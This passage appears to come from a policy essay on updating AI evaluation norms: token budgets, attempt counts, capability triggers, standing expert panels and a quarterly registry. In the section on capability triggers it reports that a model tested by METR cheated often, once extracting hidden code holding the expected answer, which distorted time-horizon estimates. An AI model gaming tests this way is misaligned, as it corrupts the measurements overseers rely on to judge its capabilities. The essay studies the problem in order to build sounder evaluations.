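A document can remain in use after it expires and loses its official standing. The robots.txt format, which site owners use to direct crawlers, appeared in an IETF draft in 1996 that expired the next year. Crawlers and websites relied on the format for another 25 years because it still worked, before the IETF published a standard for it in 2022. An expired token limit would also stay in use, as a default in somebody's testing software, even if it had stopped working. An expiry date therefore needs a fallback that evaluators can use as soon as the norm lapses.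 Renewal also needs to require a new test, or the group will extend the old number each time out of habit.

Engineers can also split a standard into a stable text and a list that changes more often. TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in 2018, describes how two computers agree on a method for exchanging keys. The methods themselves have numbers in a public registry, where experts can add new ones without reopening the text. Browser makers used this process to adopt the hybrid of ML-KEM and an older method. But the dispute over using ML-KEM alone shows that a registry entry can become as contentious as a standard once buyers treat it as an endorsement.

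An evaluation norm could have the same structure. The text would tell evaluators to use the registry's current token limit for each kind of task and to name the version they used. The registry would need stricter rules than most about who may change it, because a company that wants a low limit would try to change the registry instead of the text.

### Triggers tied to measured capabilities

A group can tie changes in a norm to events instead of dates. For example, it might drop a benchmark when the best score passes 90%, or require outside testing when a model's time horizon passes 40 hours. Such triggers adjust to the actual speed of progress, which neither expert forecasts nor past trends reliably predict, but they work only if evaluators agree on the measurement.

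METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows what happens when the measurement fails. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
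| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Whether a 40-hour trigger fired would have depended on a scoring choice. METR considered none of the figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That judgement was sensible, but a trigger is supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

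The token budget can shift the date a trigger is met just as much. AISI estimates that the leading models' horizon on its cybersecurity tasks, at 80% success, is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million, a difference of 2.8 doublings. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon on these tasks doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, an evaluator using the smaller budget would find the trigger met about 13 months later than one using the larger budget.

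Tests also become unreliable when models approach the limit of what they can measure. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Metavert reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people that long, and the Mythos Preview estimate of 17.4 hours has an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. A trigger set at 40 hours would therefore be unreliable. A group should set its triggers well inside the test's range and add one near the top of that range to start work on harder tasks. It should also allow time for testing, which takes METR at least one to two weeks per model.

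### Standing panels and panels with AI members

A standing panel avoids the months of recruitment that a new Delphi study needs. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had reached its tenth wave by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The eighth wave repeated a question from nine months earlier about how much AI will matter by 2040, on a scale from 1 to 10 on which electricity is an 8. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the average rose by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters.

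The same people answered, so the change cannot come from a different mix of panellists, as it could if an institute recruited a new panel every year. The average rose only slightly, but 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts.

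A standing panel can also repeat a flawed question, and the organisers must then either keep it or break the series. In its first report the institute stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the question had asked what share of the panel would pick "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. A panellist who was certain of moderate progress, but expected a fifth of the others to pick "rapid", would have answered 20%. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute reworded the report after criticism.

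Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, tried to make a panel smaller and quicker by adding a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first of three test phases, Gemini answered the questions behind six published consensus statements, on subjects such as concussion and back pain, using only public evidence from before the experts met. It reached the same conclusion as the experts on 95% of the items. In the second phase, six clinicians and Gemini independently rated 20 statements about chronic insomnia, and their ratings agreed in direction 95% of the time.

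In the last phase, a working trial, six senior experts answered 143 questions about endurance running in a single round, and six answered 159 about strength and mixed training. Both panels reached some form of consensus on more than 90% of the items, and the sixth expert's written reasons added no new themes. Gemini's answers differed from the strength panel's on four items, all of which depended more on practical judgement than on published evidence. Speed and Metwally conclude that the model has knowledge of the literature but lacks experience.

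These results are weaker than they look. Gemini may have been trained on the six published statements, as models had been on SWE-bench Verified tasks, and limiting the documents it could consult would not remove any such exposure. The 90% includes "conditional consensus", in which experts give different ratings but a facilitator decides that their reasons are compatible. The same facilitator prepared the items, prompted Gemini and sorted the written reasons into categories. On a panel of six, one vote shifts the result by 17 percentage points. Four supporters make 67%, which Speed and Metwally count as a weaker form of consensus, and three make 50%, which fails. The work took place at Google Research, which belongs to the company that sells Gemini.

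Advice on exercise and sleep also rests on decades of publications, whereas the useful evidence about token limits may be a few weeks old and stored in log files. A model that summarises the literature would tend to recommend an outdated limit. It would also help decide how evaluators test its successors. A model could still save a standing panel a lot of work on narrower tasks, such as collecting every new test run relevant to an item before the panellists vote. Reinke and colleagues used AI tools in a similar supporting role.

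### What frequent revision costs

Each revision makes it harder to compare new results with old ones. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured under its old method, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. Its time horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. A reader who compared the old figure for GPT-4 with the new one for GPT-5 would mistake part of the change in method for progress by the models. To check how much its change of testing software mattered, METR also ran five models on the same tasks with both the old and new programs. The time horizons were similar, though two models succeeded more often with the old program.

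People also tire of revisions. The panel run by Saeri and colleagues lost about 11% of its members per round. At that rate, a panel with monthly rounds would have only a quarter of its members left after a year. The loss would probably slow, since the least committed leave first, but those who stay are unlikely to be typical.

Companies that must comply with a norm have a different complaint, which is that it can change while they are testing. If the limit doubles halfway through a three-month test, the company has to start again, while a rival that finished a week before the change does not. Long notice periods, such as the Model Context Protocol's twelve months, solve this for software. But agents' time horizon grows about sevenfold in that time, so an evaluation norm needs a shorter notice period, perhaps 90 days, and a rule that the version in force when a test begins applies until it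 ends.

Revision also gives interested parties more chances to steer the result. Following a standards group for four hours a week costs about $21,000 a year at $100 an hour. A small evaluator may be able to raise the money once, for work that ends after 18 months. If the norm is never finished, the evaluator has to pay every year, and the companies that can pay indefinitely will face fewer and fewer opponents. The best protection is to reopen a question only when there is new evidence that others can reproduce, not just because someone keeps asking.

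### An update rule for attempts and tokens

Evaluators A, B and C disagree about how to test an agent on a software bug. Some parts of their dispute become outdated faster than others, so a workable norm would treat the parts separately.

| Part | What it contains | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Core text | The definition of an attempt, what to report, and the method for finding the token limit | Once a year at most |
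| Registry | The current token limit for each kind of task, and the rule for scoring cheating | Every quarter if new runs justify it |
| Risk tolerance | The success rate a test must be able to rule out, such as 5% | When the official responsible decides |

The number of attempts needs no regular updates, because it follows from the tolerance. Ruling out a 5% success rate takes 59 straight failures whether the model dates from 2024 or 2027. Evaluators who only need to know whether the agent can do the task may need fewer attempts, since they can stop at the first success. For an agent with a 20% chance per attempt, that takes about five attempts on average. Evaluators who want to estimate the success rate itself can stop once the estimate is precise enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces free software that allocates more runs where results are uncertain. *Knowing When to Stop* reports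 that a method of this kind removed between 57% and 97% of the planned runs in nine trials without changing the overall conclusions.

For the token limit, the norm could borrow a test from McFadyen and colleagues. They compare the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

growth = (score at limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

Dividing the gain from doubling the budget by log₁₀ 2, about 0.3, gives the growth expected from a tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues treat growth below one percentage point as a sign that the curve has nearly levelled off. If one run in 500 succeeds in the second half of its budget, it adds 0.2 points, which gives a growth of 0.7, so the limit stands. With two such runs, growth is 1.3 and the limit would have to rise.

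The registry could require five late successes in 500 runs before it raises a limit, so that one lucky run does not double everybody's computing bill. If the true growth lay exactly on the one-point line, chance would produce five or more late successes only about 2% of the time. If 2% of all runs failed at the limit but would have succeeded with double the budget, the rule would fail to raise the limit about 3% of the time. Both figures assume independent runs, but repeated runs of the same few hard tasks are not quite independent, so the true error rates would be somewhat higher.

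On some tasks, scores keep rising throughout the range of affordable token budgets. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on AISI's cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, but all six models tested on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, had levelled off within 16,000. The registry therefore needs a separate entry for each kind of task, with a budget ceiling based on cost. An evaluator who reaches the ceiling while the score is still rising would report that score as a minimum. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" that could supply the entries.

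Suppose the registry sets a limit of 10 million tokens for bug-fixing tasks in January. In March someone runs a new model with a limit of 20 million and finds nine successes in 500 runs that came after 10 million tokens. An independent evaluator repeats the runs and gets a similar result. The maintainers propose raising the limit to 20 million, allow two weeks for objections supported by other runs, and publish the change in April. Anyone may submit runs, including developers, but developers don't vote on the entry. Evaluator C, who stopped at 2 million, was outside the norm in both versions. A company that started testing in February finishes under the January limit and names that version in its results.

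With a month for runs and objections and three months in force, agents' time horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.9 before the next revision, compared with 22 for the guide. Because the tokens needed grow no faster than task length, the registry could set each limit at twice the level where scores flattened and expect it to last the quarter. If progress followed METR's faster trend, with a doubling every 89 days, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 2.6 and the margin would be too small.

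An entry would lapse if nobody retested it for six months. Evaluators would then have to find the levelling-off point themselves, which is more work but stops them from choosing an arbitrary limit. To keep results comparable, the maintainers could run a few reference models under the old and new limits at every change and publish the difference. These should be open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, because a developer can withdraw a model that it hosts. For cheating, the registry could require two scores, one counting cheating attempts as failures and the other counting them as successes. A wide gap between them would be a reason not to rely on either.

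At AISI's average of about $10 a run, 500 runs on each of three models for each of four kinds of task cost about $60,000 a quarter. Developers spend far more than that on testing, but it is a lot for a volunteer project, and Australia's experience suggests that the updates will stop when the grant ends.

The risk tolerance needs its own schedule for review, because a single success by a stronger model can do more harm even though the arithmetic of 59 failures stays the same. An official who accepted a 10% success rate when the agent could only break into a small company's website should have to decide again when it can attempt a hospital network. The registry can notify the official whenever a limit rises or a model solves a kind of task that no earlier model could, and include the evidence and a deadline for answering.
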